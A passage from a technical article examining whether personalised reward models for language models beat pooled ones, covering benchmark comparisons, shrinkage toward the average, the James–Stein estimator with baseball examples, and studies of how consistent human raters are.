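On PRISM, the pooled model equals or beats every personalised method except Meta Reward Modeling. The fair comparison between these two uses embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each answer) from the same reward model, Skywork V1. Skywork V2 is newer and its own predictions were 0.8 points better, but the table has no pooled model built on it. With V1 embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling scores 64.9% and the pooled model scores 64.4%. Pooling adds 4.9 points to the V1 base model, and personalising adds another 0.5. On Reddit TLDR, pooling adds 5.5 points and personalising adds another 1.2.

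Even the 0.5 points may not all come from personal weights. With only one basis reward function, each person has a single weight, and changing its size doesn't change which answer scores higher. Unless adaptation reverses the weight's sign, everybody gets the same predictions, so a one-function version is in effect another pooled model. Yet when Cai and colleagues increased the number of functions from one to two, accuracy improved only slightly.

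These results are probably free of the formatting error. Cai and colleagues don't mention the error, but brackets around the rejected answers would have pushed every trained model towards 98%, and none of theirs scored above 70%.

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), from April 2026, has the largest lead over a pooled model on real raters. It represents a person's tastes as a bell curve, which is wide when the person has made few or inconsistent choices, and derives their weights from the overlap between this curve and one for each basis reward function. Unlike the methods built on Skywork, it trains the whole language model underneath, a small one called Qwen3-0.6B. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports these results:

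| Dataset | Pooled model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Reddit TLDR (150 comparisons per rater) | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 94.7% | 92.6% | 96.6% |

VRF beats the pooled model by 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on Reddit TLDR. LoRe led by 7.4 points on the most diverse PersonalLLM users in its developers' own tests, but it is 1.4 points behind in this comparison.

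### Why do personal weights add so little?

VRF's lead on PersonalLLM falls from 4.9 points to 1.9 as the simulated users become more alike, so a small lead on real raters might mean that their preferences seldom conflict. However, the survey behind Community Alignment found wide differences in values within each of its five countries, so it is unlikely that its participants all want the same answers.

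People's preferences could differ a lot without personalisation improving accuracy. Suppose half of people choose one of two answers 80% of the time, while the other half are undecided and choose it 50% of the time. Predicting that answer for everyone is right 65% of the time. Knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help, because no other prediction would do better for either group. If the second group instead choose that answer only 40% of the time, the pooled prediction is right 60% of the time and a personalised one 70%. Personalisation therefore improves held-out accuracy only when someone prefers a different answer from the majority, not when their preference is merely stronger or weaker.

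Uncontested test pairs also reduce the measured gain from personalising. If personal weights improved accuracy by ten points on contested pairs, but only one pair in twenty was contested, the overall gain would be half a point. CoPL's simulated test showed that overall accuracy can hide what happens on contested pairs. Neither Eldagla and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues reports accuracy on these pairs, and it is difficult to measure with PRISM because its participants didn't judge the same answers.

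A second explanation is that researchers have too few comparisons from each person. This is plausible for PRISM, where LoRe trailed the pooled model by 1.4 points in Cai and colleagues' tests. It led by 0.5 points on Reddit TLDR, which had far more comparisons per rater. A poor starting point makes this shortage more harmful. In the VRF paper's tests on the most diverse PersonalLLM users, PReF predicted 94.4% of the raters' choices but only 81.1% for new users with nine comparisons each. The pooled model scored 90.5% for the same new users, so they would have done better without personalisation. This may be partly because PReF pulls new users' weights weakly towards zero rather than towards the raters' average.

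A shortage of comparisons is a less convincing explanation for the result on Community Alignment. Its raters had a median of 225 comparisons, about as many as the invented users whose preferences Eldagla and colleagues recovered. Personal deviations added nothing even for the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 with at least 250.

The number of comparisons needed from each person depends on how much people differ. Small differences take more comparisons to measure, but measuring them hardly improves predictions of which answer a person will choose. In the earlier single-weight example, the population mean counted as four extra observations. If the variance between people were 0.01 instead of 1, it would count as 400, and 225 observations from one person would move their estimated weight only 36% of the way from the mean to the value estimated from their data alone. With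 a population mean of 0.5, someone whose weight is 0.6 picks the more formal answer 65% of the time, compared with 62% for someone at the mean, so the pooled weight already predicts the answer they are more likely to choose.

The remaining explanation is that the embeddings had lost the information before anyone tried to personalise them. Skywork's reward models learned from pooled comparisons, and such training does not reward preserving a distinction on which people's opposing tastes cancel out. Neither planted-preference test could detect this loss, because Eldagla and colleagues defined the artificial preferences in terms of the embeddings, which guaranteed that the embeddings contained the relevant information.

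Barreto and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this explanation. They trained an ordinary reward model on everybody's choices without recording who made them, then refitted its last layer to each new user. Refitting did not improve it. The reward-feature model started from the same language model and also fitted a weighted sum for each user, but it had learned its basis functions using the raters' identities. It reached about 70%. They concluded that functions learned without identities can't capture how people differ.

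The refitted layer may also have failed because it overfitted, even if the necessary information was present. Each new user supplied ten comparisons, and the last layer of a language model has far more weights than the 32 in a reward-feature model. The raters were also simulated, and their tastes probably conflicted more sharply than those of real people do.

The evidence from the Skywork embeddings is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or formatting, and measured the direction of each difference in the embeddings. The directions for safety and for values were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, so a weighted sum of these embeddings could hardly distinguish someone who cares about one from someone who cares about the other. But the embeddings preserved many differences in style. Separate halves of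 the examples gave similar directions for confidence, fluency and formatting, so a strong taste for confident answers should have been detectable.

VRF avoids frozen embeddings, and its 1.7-point lead on PRISM is larger than Meta Reward Modeling's 0.5. That fits the idea that frozen embeddings limit personalisation, but the gain seems to depend on VRF's training loss. This loss treats a prediction as uncertain when the basis reward functions that matter to a person disagree about a pair, and such pairs affect training less. When VRF was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%, even though it still trained the whole language model and gave everyone personal weights.

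The pooled model of Cai and colleagues, which uses frozen Skywork embeddings, scored 64.4% on PRISM, higher than VRF scored with personal weights and a fully trained language model. The comparison is rough because the two groups formed their pairs differently, but training a strong base model on other people's choices appears to improve accuracy more than adding personalisation to a weaker one.

VRF's developers did not try giving every user the same average weights after training. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the 1.7 points comes from knowing who the user is, and how much from a training method that would also have improved a pooled model.

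## Who is worse off for starting from the average?

Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimated weights toward the average, is likely to raise accuracy averaged over everyone while lowering it for some people. It reduces the noise in everyone's estimates but adds an error that grows with a person's distance from the average, so it helps people with ordinary tastes but can make the model less accurate for people with unusual ones.

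### The break-even distance

In the earlier single-weight example, people's weights for formality had a variance of 1. After four observations, the estimate from a person's own data also had an error variance of 1, so shrinkage put her final estimate halfway between the mean and that estimate.

Going only halfway cuts the noise variance to a quarter, 0.25. But someone whose true weight lies a distance Δ from the mean will, on average, end up 0.5Δ short of it. Her expected squared error is therefore

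0.25Δ² + 0.25

If the variance between people and the error variance of one person's data are both 1, an estimate from her data alone has an expected squared error of 1, however far she is from the mean. Shrinking that estimate toward the mean gives the same expected error when Δ² = 3, where Δ is her distance from the mean. Shrinkage therefore helps people within 1.73 standard deviations of the mean and harms the rest, about 8% of people if preferences follow a bell curve. With n observations per person, the break-even point is Δ² = 2τ² + σ²/n, where τ² is the variance between people and σ² is the error variance of one observation.

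| Observations | Average error, own data only | Average error, with shrinkage | Break-even distance | Share of people worse off | Error at distance 3, own data only | Error at distance 3, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.45 | 1% | 4.00 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 8% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 36 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 15% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

As people supply more data, the share who would do better without the pool rises, then levels off at about 16%. However, those people lose less from using it.

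Squared error doesn't show whose predictions get worse. With one basis reward function, the model ranks two answers correctly whenever it gets the sign of the weight right. Suppose the mean weight is 1 and two people have true weights of 3 and −1. Both are two standard deviations from the mean, so they have the same squared error. After four observations, the model almost always gets the sign right for the first person, with or without shrinkage. For the second, it gets the sign right 84% of the time using only her own data, but only 50% of the time with shrinkage.

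Shrinkage makes the model more likely to get the sign wrong for the 16% of this population with a negative weight, and less likely for the 84% with a positive weight. Some of the 16% are well inside the break-even distance. For someone with a weight of −0.2, shrinkage reduces the squared error, yet the model gets her sign wrong 79% of the time instead of 42%. She is almost indifferent to formality, so the mistake does her little harm. Shrinkage does the most harm to people with strong tastes opposite to the average.

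### A guarantee about the total

The calculation so far assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve whose mean and spread the developer knows. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can reduce total error without this assumption. Suppose there are N people, and each person's own estimate ŵ_i has normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The version of their estimator that shrinks towards the average is

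w_i = w̄ + (1 − (N − 3)/S)(ŵ_i − w̄), where S = Σ(ŵ_i − w̄)²

Here w̄ is the average of the N estimates and S measures how scattered they are. A larger S weakens the pull towards w̄. If N is at least 4, the expected total squared error is lower than with everyone's own estimates, whatever the true weights are. Efron and Hastie's textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* explains that this is possible because noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true values, and shrinking them towards w̄ removes the excess.

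The theorem applies to the total error across everyone, so estimates for some individuals can still get worse. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that were hits) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The method moved every player's average 79% of the way to the group's average. This cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

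One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. He began the season with an average of .400, which the estimator reduced to .290, and he hit .346 the rest of the way. His early average was only slightly closer than the shrunken estimate because he had started with a lucky streak, so this one season understates how much less accurate shrinkage makes his estimate. Efron and Hastie simulated 1,000 starts to the season, with 90 attempts per player, treating each player's later average as his true ability. The typical error in Clemente's estimate was .049 using only his own results and .077 with shrinkage, and all 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were too low. Shrinkage also increased the typical error for three other players, and these four were the two best and two worst hitters.

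Efron and Morris note that, with N people, one person's expected squared error can at worst be about N/4 times what it would be from their own data alone. This happens when everyone else is alike and that person is about √N standard errors away. The others' similarity keeps the estimated spread low, so the method pulls the exception about halfway to the average.

The theorem gives even less protection to a new user like Clara. It applies to people whose own estimates help determine the pooled mean w̄ and spread S, but a developer usually calculates these before she arrives. An unusual rater widens the estimated spread, which weakens the pull on everyone. Clara arrives too late to do this, so her expected error grows without limit the further she is from the mean. If many new users differ from the raters, even their total error can be higher than if each estimate used only that user's own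 data.

### Limiting the pull

In an earlier article, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise between the shrunken estimate and the one based only on the person's own data. One simple version shrinks as usual but never moves the estimate more than a fixed distance from the person's own.

Suppose shrinkage can move an estimate by at most one standard error, which is 1 after four observations in the formality example. If Clara's own estimate is 2 and the mean is 0, shrinkage moves her estimate to 1, which is just within the limit. If her own estimate is 4, ordinary shrinkage would move it to 2, but the limit stops it at 3. With this limit, no one's expected squared error can exceed 2, however unusual their preferences, and the population average rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

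Efron and Hastie's simulation included a limit of one standard error:

| | Own results only | Shrinkage | Shrinkage with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error for Clemente (true average .346) | .049 | .077 | .056 |
| Typical error for a middling player (.264) | .047 | .011 | .021 |
| Total squared error, all 18 players | .0384 | .0235 | .0195 |

The player near the middle lost some of his gain, but the total error fell further because the few players at the extremes had accounted for most of what remained.

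A limit applies equally to unusual people and unlucky ones, though. With a slightly tighter limit on the original data, Efron and Morris kept 80% of the expected reduction in error and cut the highest expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52. Clemente's estimate rose to .351, very close to the right answer. But Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, had only been unlucky. He already had the largest error of any player, and the limit made it larger by keeping his estimate closer to his bad start.

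None of the reward models described so far has a limit of this kind. Meta Reward Modeling does nearly the opposite, because its single small adaptation step restricts how far each user's model can move from the shared starting point, whatever that user's choices suggest. Cai and colleagues instead try to protect people with unusual preferences during training.

### Training for people who are hard to predict

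Their method, the Robust Personalization Objective, changes how much each rater affects the shared starting weights and basis reward functions. After the simulated adaptation step, it multiplies rater i's loss L_i on the query set by

σ((L_i − c) / 0.5)

where c is a cutoff set so that about half the raters in the batch are above it. A rater whose loss is 1 above the cutoff gets a multiplier of 0.88, and one whose loss is 1 below gets 0.12. The starting point therefore moves towards one from which the model can predict the harder raters.

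Cai and colleagues expect a high loss from people whose choices are inconsistent as well as from people with unusual taste, and no set of weights can predict someone who chooses at random. Their formula sums the loss over comparisons, so a rater with more comparisons can also look harder to predict. Small batches worked best overall, so their main experiments used two raters at a time, which means a "hard" rater was only harder to predict than one other person. With batches of eight, the method did better for the worst-served tenth of users but worse on average. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of raters rather than the hardest half didn't help even the worst-served users.

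On PRISM, the objective raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, and for the worst-served tenth of raters from 37.5% to 37.9%. The standard deviations over 20 random splits were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.3 points, so most of these small gains may come from a slightly better model for everyone.

### Is anyone really at 38%?

A score of 37.9% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues attribute such scores to diverse or atypical preferences. But they identified the worst-served users by their scores on the test pairs and reported those same scores, and the lowest scores on short tests reflect a lot of bad luck.

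To see how much, suppose the model is equally good for everybody and has a 64.9% chance of being right on each pair, which is its overall accuracy for new users. The number of correct predictions per person then follows a binomial distribution. Sorting people by score and averaging the lowest tenth, fifth and half gives:

| Group | Reported accuracy | Luck alone, 4 test pairs each | Luck alone, 10 pairs | Luck alone, 15 pairs |
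|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 21% | 37% | 43% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 46% | 53% | 55% |

With ten independent pairs each, luck reproduces all three reported figures to within a point, even though nobody in the calculation is badly served.

Ten test pairs per participant is plausible. Participants had about six conversations each, half of them reserved for testing, and a conversation can supply several pairs. Researchers often take only one pair from each exchange, which keeps personal test sets small. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, for example, compares only the highest-scored reply with the lowest. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out pairs per PRISM participant. Four pairs each would be too few to explain the results, because chance would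 push the worst tenth well below the reported figure.

If each person had 15 test pairs, luck would explain only part of the shortfall. To explain the rest, the model's true accuracy would have to vary between people with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The model would then be right about 49% of the time for the tenth of people it really serves worst, which is no better than tossing a coin but well above 38%. If some people had fewer pairs than others, luck would explain more of the shortfall, because scores based on fewer pairs are more erratic.

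The calculation also accounts for most of the gain reported for the Robust Personalization Objective. If overall accuracy rises from 64.5% to 64.9% and everyone has ten pairs, the lowest tenth of scores rises by about 0.6 points with no special help for those people, compared with the 0.7 points reported for new users.

A fairer test would use half of each person's held-out pairs to find the worst-served users and the other half to score them. People who had only been unlucky would return to the average, and anyone still below 50% would probably have tastes that the model gets backwards. Reddit TLDR is better suited to this, because each annotator has nearly 1,900 test pairs and luck would typically move a score by only about one point. But it has only 20 annotators in each group, so the worst tenth is two people. Cai and colleagues mention scores below chance only on PRISM, as one would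 expect if short tests are largely to blame.

### People who give no feedback

A person who never compares answers keeps the pooled weights. In the formality example, her expected squared error is Δ² rather than 0.25Δ² + 0.25. For someone two standard deviations from the mean, the error is 4.00 instead of 1.25.

People near the mean are better off giving no feedback, because four noisy choices do them more harm than good, even with the correct prior. Δ² is the smaller of the two whenever Δ is below 0.58, which is true of 44% of people if preferences follow a bell curve. So a developer who compares users who gave feedback with users who didn't could find little difference on average, even though the few users far from the mean are much worse off if they give none.

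Eldagla and colleagues found that new users did no worse on average with the shared weights than with adapted ones. This is reassuring about most people who give no feedback, but an average over 60 users could hide two or three for whom adaptation mattered a great deal.

Their users had also made comparisons, since otherwise there would have been nothing to test. The same is true of every experiment on new users described so far. Cai and colleagues define "unseen users" as people absent from training who still provide a few examples. Nobody has measured how well the pooled weights suit people who would never provide any, and those people may have different tastes. Someone who finds the default answers irritating might complain constantly or stop using the chatbot.

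### People missing from the pool

The break-even distance is measured from the raters' mean, not from the average of people like the user. If a group is missing from the pool, shrinking estimates toward that mean can therefore harm most people in the group.

Suppose the weight that raters place on formality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while a group missing from the pool has a mean of 2 and the same variance. After four observations per person, the missing group's average squared error is 1.5 with shrinkage toward the raters' mean, compared with 1 using only each person's own data. About 61% of the missing group would be better off without the pool, compared with 8% of people like the raters. After 36 observations, the gap in average squared error narrows to 0.14 versus 0.11.

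Now suppose the developer recruits from the missing group until it makes up a tenth of the raters. The mean moves only to 0.2, but the variance rises to 1.36, so every new user's own choices count for more. The group's average error falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. A few unusual raters can therefore help people like them without moving the average much, as long as the developer estimates the spread as well as the mean.

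The PRISM experiments can't show whether the pooled weights suit people with few conversations. Bose and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than six from both the pool and the test, and Cai and colleagues adopted the same rule.

Even plenty of feedback won't rescue someone from a missing group if the basis reward functions don't measure what she cares about.

### When the reward model is right but the answers don't improve

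A reward model only scores answers. Developers usually change what a chatbot writes or how a robot moves by training a policy, the model that produces the behaviour, to earn higher rewards. Each person's policy may start from the same initial policy, and this second shared starting point can also put some people at a disadvantage.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated robots. Each scripted user has a target speed for the robot and, in some tests, also a target energy use or body height. Kim and Choi trained a separate reward model for each user until it predicted at least 90% of that user's held-out choices. They then trained a policy for each user, always starting from the same randomly initialised policy.

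Satisfaction was scored from 0 to 1, according to how closely the robot's movement matched what the user wanted. Across 12 users who differed only in preferred speed, satisfaction with one of the two robots averaged 0.34. The policies mostly satisfied people who wanted slow movement. For a user whose target speed was 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even after training increased from 400,000 steps to 3.2 million. A bonus for trying new behaviour helped some of the poorly served users but didn't close the gap.

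The likely reason is that the initial policy never runs at close to the right speed. If everything it tries is about equally bad for a user, her reward model gives training almost no signal, even if it would rank faster runs well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified kind of policy, showing that the initial policy can affect which of two reward models improves it faster. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful a reward model will be.

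Kim and Choi get round the problem by starting one user's training from a policy trained for another. Their method, CurriPO, trains a policy for one user, saves it, and tests every saved policy against every user's reward model. It then picks a user whom the saved policies serve poorly but not hopelessly, and starts her training from the one that suits her best. A user who wants to run fast can therefore start from a policy trained for someone who wants to run slightly less fast. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that her own reward model rates highest. For the same 12 users, average satisfaction rose to 0.51. It fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the order in which users were trained. Here, too, people far from the common starting point gained more from starting with policies trained for similar users.

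The initial policy in these experiments was random, not trained on pooled preferences, and Kim and Choi leave language models to future work. A chatbot can already write in many styles before any personal training, so fewer of its users should be impossible to serve, though some could still be difficult. Suppose a user wants a kind of answer that the shared chatbot writes once in a thousand attempts, and the developer uses her reward model to choose the best of 40 answers. Even with a perfect reward model, she will get what she wants only 4% of the time, because in the other 96% none of the 40 answers is the kind she wants.

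## Does the average describe any individual?

Shrinkage does the most harm to people far from the average, so it matters how many people are close to it. When each person's preferences are described by many weights, nobody may be close to the average, even if it predicts most people's choices.

Someone who says pooled weights describe people could mean that a real person has those weights, that most people's weights are close to them, or that they predict most people's choices. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

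### Three separate claims

Take formality as the only basis reward function again, and consider four small groups:

| People's weights | Mean | Does anyone have it? | Is it close to most people's? | Does it predict most people's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 0, 3 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1.9, 1.9, 2.1, 2.1 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.7 | 0.1 | No | Yes | No |

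In the third group, the mean is three times as large as most people's weight. When one answer is a point more formal than the other, the mean gives it a 95% chance of being chosen, although three of the four people would choose it only 73% of the time. But everyone in the group prefers formal answers, so the mean always correctly predicts which answer each person is more likely to choose. In the fourth group, the mean is within 0.2 of three people's weights but predicts the wrong answer for all three.

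Held-out accuracy tests only whether pooled weights predict choices. A pooled model could score well even if its weights are not close to any individual's.

### Thirteen likes and dislikes

The simulated raters that Barreto and colleagues used to test reward-feature models show how this happens with many weights. Each rater has a weight of +1 or −1 for each of 13 features of an answer, so there are 8,192 possible raters. The probability that a rater likes a feature, p, is the same for every feature.

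If p is 0.5, likes and dislikes cancel out and the population mean is zero for every feature. That mean describes someone indifferent to everything, and the simulation contains no such person. Everyone in it is √13 ≈ 3.6 away from the mean, because each of their 13 weights differs from it by 1.

Yet the mean is still the best single guess. For any guess g, the average squared distance to a randomly chosen person is

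13 + ‖g‖²

The expected squared distance between a guess g and a new user's weights is smallest when g is zero, the mean. Using a randomly chosen rater's weights as the guess gives 13 + 13 = 26, so two people are typically √26 ≈ 5.1 apart. Only 5% of other people are closer to a given person than the mean is, because they would have to share at least ten of that person's 13 tastes. But the mean gives every answer the same reward, so it can't predict which answer anyone will choose.

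Now suppose that 80% of people like each feature:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight for each feature | 0 | 0.6 |
| Typical distance from a person to the mean | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Typical distance between two people | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| People who like all 13 features | 0.01% | 5.5% |
| Choices predicted by the mean | 50% | about 72% |

Nobody has a weight of 0.6 for anything, but the mean ranks answers exactly as someone who likes all 13 features would. Only 5.5% of people fit that description, since 0.8¹³ = 0.055, and 77% dislike at least two features. The mean nevertheless predicts more than half of the choices of about 99% of people. (The last row and this figure assume that differences between answers follow the same bell curve for every feature, independently of one another. Real features overlap, because longer answers contain more adverbs, for instance.)

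### The average airman

The US Air Force found the same problem with body measurements. In the technical note *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) took ten measurements of 4,063 airmen and looked for anyone who was average on all of them. He counted men within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean as approximately average, which included roughly the middle 25% to 30% on most measurements. The last column below shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated, calculated from the share who passed each one separately.

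| Average on | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| and chest | 302 | 266 |
| and sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| and crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| and torso | 28 | 6 |
| and hips | 12 | 2 |
| and neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| and waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| and thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| and crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Many more men remained than predicted in the last column because measurements of the same body are related, but this only delayed the result. Daniels then looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men and found that only 62 fell within the middle 40% of airmen. He had chosen the ten measurements for their use in designing clothes, and expected that measurements for cockpits would give much the same result.

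If preference weights vary independently and each follows a bell curve, 24% of people are within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on any given weight, 5.6% on both of two weights, and about one person in 100,000 on all of eight.

But Daniels's test is stricter than prediction requires. Clothing has to fit on every measurement, so a jacket with the right chest and the wrong sleeves doesn't fit. A reward model adds up its weighted scores, so errors in different weights can cancel out, and an error matters only if it changes which answer comes first. Daniels advised designing for a range instead of the average. A doorway as tall as the average man would make about half of airmen stoop, while one of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% walk through upright. A chatbot can't accommodate users this way when they want opposite things.

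### The representative individual

Economists often model a whole country's consumers as one imaginary person whose choices match everyone's combined choices. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that economists should abandon this model.

His most striking objection is that the representative consumer may prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the reverse. He takes the example from Jerison, who in 1984 constructed a case with two consumers, each receiving a fixed share of total income. The representative consumer buys exactly what the two buy together, yet prefers the situation that both like less.

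If everyone's preference weights give answer 1 a higher reward than answer 2, the population mean of those weights does too, because the difference between the two rewards is positive for each person and the average of positive numbers is positive. The mean can still give a higher reward to an answer that the majority ranks lower.

Another of Kirman's objections does apply to reward models. A representative individual that an economist builds from today's behaviour may stop being representative when policy changes. For example, a rule that limits borrowing to buy shares affects only some investors, so it would take a different representative individual to match investors' combined behaviour afterwards.

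The pooled fit has this weakness even when nobody's tastes change. For Dora, Emil and Farah, the pooled weight on formality is −0.36 when answers differ by one point in formality, but +0.30 when they differ by a tenth of a point, because Dora's strong taste then counts almost fully. The average rater therefore likes or dislikes formality depending on which answers the raters happened to compare.

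Kirman also points out that a test of a model with a representative individual tests two assumptions at once, a theory of how people behave and the idea that one person can stand in for everybody. If the model fails, the economist can't tell which was wrong. His example is that total consumption in the United States is much smoother than income. Some economists tried to explain this by giving the representative individual ever more elaborate ways of planning ahead. Clarida produced similar smoothness in a model where people planned in the ordinary way but were of different ages.

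In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of varied people and found a similar problem. A single household could account for the combined behaviour only if its preferences were unstable or had a shape that economists normally rule out. Pooled preference weights can be just as odd. If two camps of equal size have opposite preferences, the pooled user chooses at random, although none of the real users does.

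Regular behaviour in a group also does not show that its members behave regularly. Kirman describes Hildenbrand's result that, for certain distributions of income, total demand for a good always falls as its price rises, even if some individual consumers' demand does not. Similarly, pooled weights that predict well on average could come from people whose individual choices follow other patterns.

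### Perhaps people differ less than their answers do

These objections assume that people really differ. The best defence of the average is that they may differ much less than their choices suggest.

Suppose everyone has a formality weight of exactly 0.5. When two answers differ by one point in formality, each person picks the more formal one 62% of the time, so two people disagree 47% of the time even though their values are identical. If a developer fitted a separate weight to a few choices from each person, the weights would vary widely, purely from noise. The average over several hundred people would be very close to 0.5, so it would describe each person better than a weight fitted to their own answers.

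The average can be the better estimate even when some differences are real. It beats people's own data, on average, whenever the variance between people is smaller than the error variance of one person's data:

τ² < σ²/n

If the noise variance of a single observation (σ²) is 4 and the variance between people (τ²) is 0.25, a person's own answers get more weight than the group mean only after 16 observations. PRISM participants may have supplied fewer than that, and each of their choices usually carries less information than one such observation.

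To find out how much of the disagreement is noise, researchers can ask people to judge the same pair twice. Suppose person i picks answer 1 with probability p_i each time, independently of what she chose before. Then

P(a person repeats her choice) − P(two different people agree) = 2 × Var(p_i)

where Var(p_i) is the variance of this probability between people. If everyone has the same p, people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with one another. Two populations that both choose answer 1 70% of the time can look completely different on this test:

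| Population | A person repeats her choice | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses answer 1 with probability 0.7 | 58% | 58% |
| 70% always choose answer 1, 30% always choose answer 2 | 100% | 58% |

An ordinary dataset has only one judgement per person on each pair, so the judgements on a single pair can't show whether people have different stable preferences or each person's answer varies. Asking each person twice can help separate these cases, but researchers have to leave enough time for people to forget their first judgement, or agreement between the two will be too high.

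Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a fuller version of this idea, borrowed from survey research. Their model separates the difficulty of an item, a rater's stable tendencies and the circumstances of a particular session. If a rater labels an item twice and gives the same unusual label both times, the cause is probably a stable tendency, while a rater who changes her label may have been tired or distracted. For subjective tasks, they also allow the true label to differ between people. They found evidence of both stable differences between raters and noise in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

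### How consistent are raters?

Researchers who study language models seldom check whether raters agree with themselves over time. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that papers in the field rarely report how often raters do.

The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer answers that draw on their personal information. Three days after the first session, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first thought one answer much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had thought it slightly better.

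A repeat rate of 68% limits how accurately any reward model could predict choices on such pairs. If people chose their favoured answer with the same probability every time, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that knew their weights perfectly would then predict only 80% of single choices correctly. If people were certain about some pairs and undecided about others, the limit would be lower, down to 68%. The strongest pooled model in the earlier comparison scored 64.4% on PRISM, and some of the remaining 36 points are probably due to noise in people's choices.

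With 75 pairs, the estimate could easily be ten points out, and a participant who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pairs, and the study can't measure how much people differ, only how noisy their judgements are.

The best evidence for that comparison comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney transplant. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants saw the same six pairs of patients twice in each of up to ten sessions. Three of the pairs were contested. The table shows how often participants made their own more frequent choice, and how often they would have done so if everyone had shared the same odds of choosing each patient (calculated for 20 repeats each).

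| Contested pair | Split between the patients | Expected if everyone shared the same odds | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% to 37% | 64% | 86% |
| 2 | 53% to 47% | 59% | 86% |
| 3 | 72% to 28% | 72% | 88% |

The group was almost evenly divided on the second pair, but most individuals leaned one way or the other. Noise can't explain this, so averaging their views would lose real differences.

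Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each participant's choices and compared predictions over every possible pair of patients. With logistic regression, models of two different people made the same prediction for 78% of pairs on average, compared with 83% for models of the same person from two different sessions. The gap is small, even though people differ clearly on contested pairs, partly because many pairs are uncontested. Also, each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 choices, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even for an artificial participant that always followed the same rule, single-session models made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs.

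Participants were less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar priority, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Choices about kidneys may be more stable than choices between chatbot answers, though, because participants compare five listed facts about each patient instead of several paragraphs of text.

People can also judge language consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. Each rater's scores were highly stable when they saw the same pair again, but agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, judging similarity is a different task from judging which answer is better.

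### When a stable answer isn't a preference

Consistency alone doesn't show that a rater has expressed a value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could repeat their ratings perfectly, so their disagreement would pass the repetition test as a real difference between people, even if they would have agreed about a clearer question.

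Inconsistency doesn't always average out either. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same exchange more than once. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. In 20% of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, the same participant's two scores differed by at least 15 points. A participant who uses the scale differently on another day might still prefer the same answer in a comparison.

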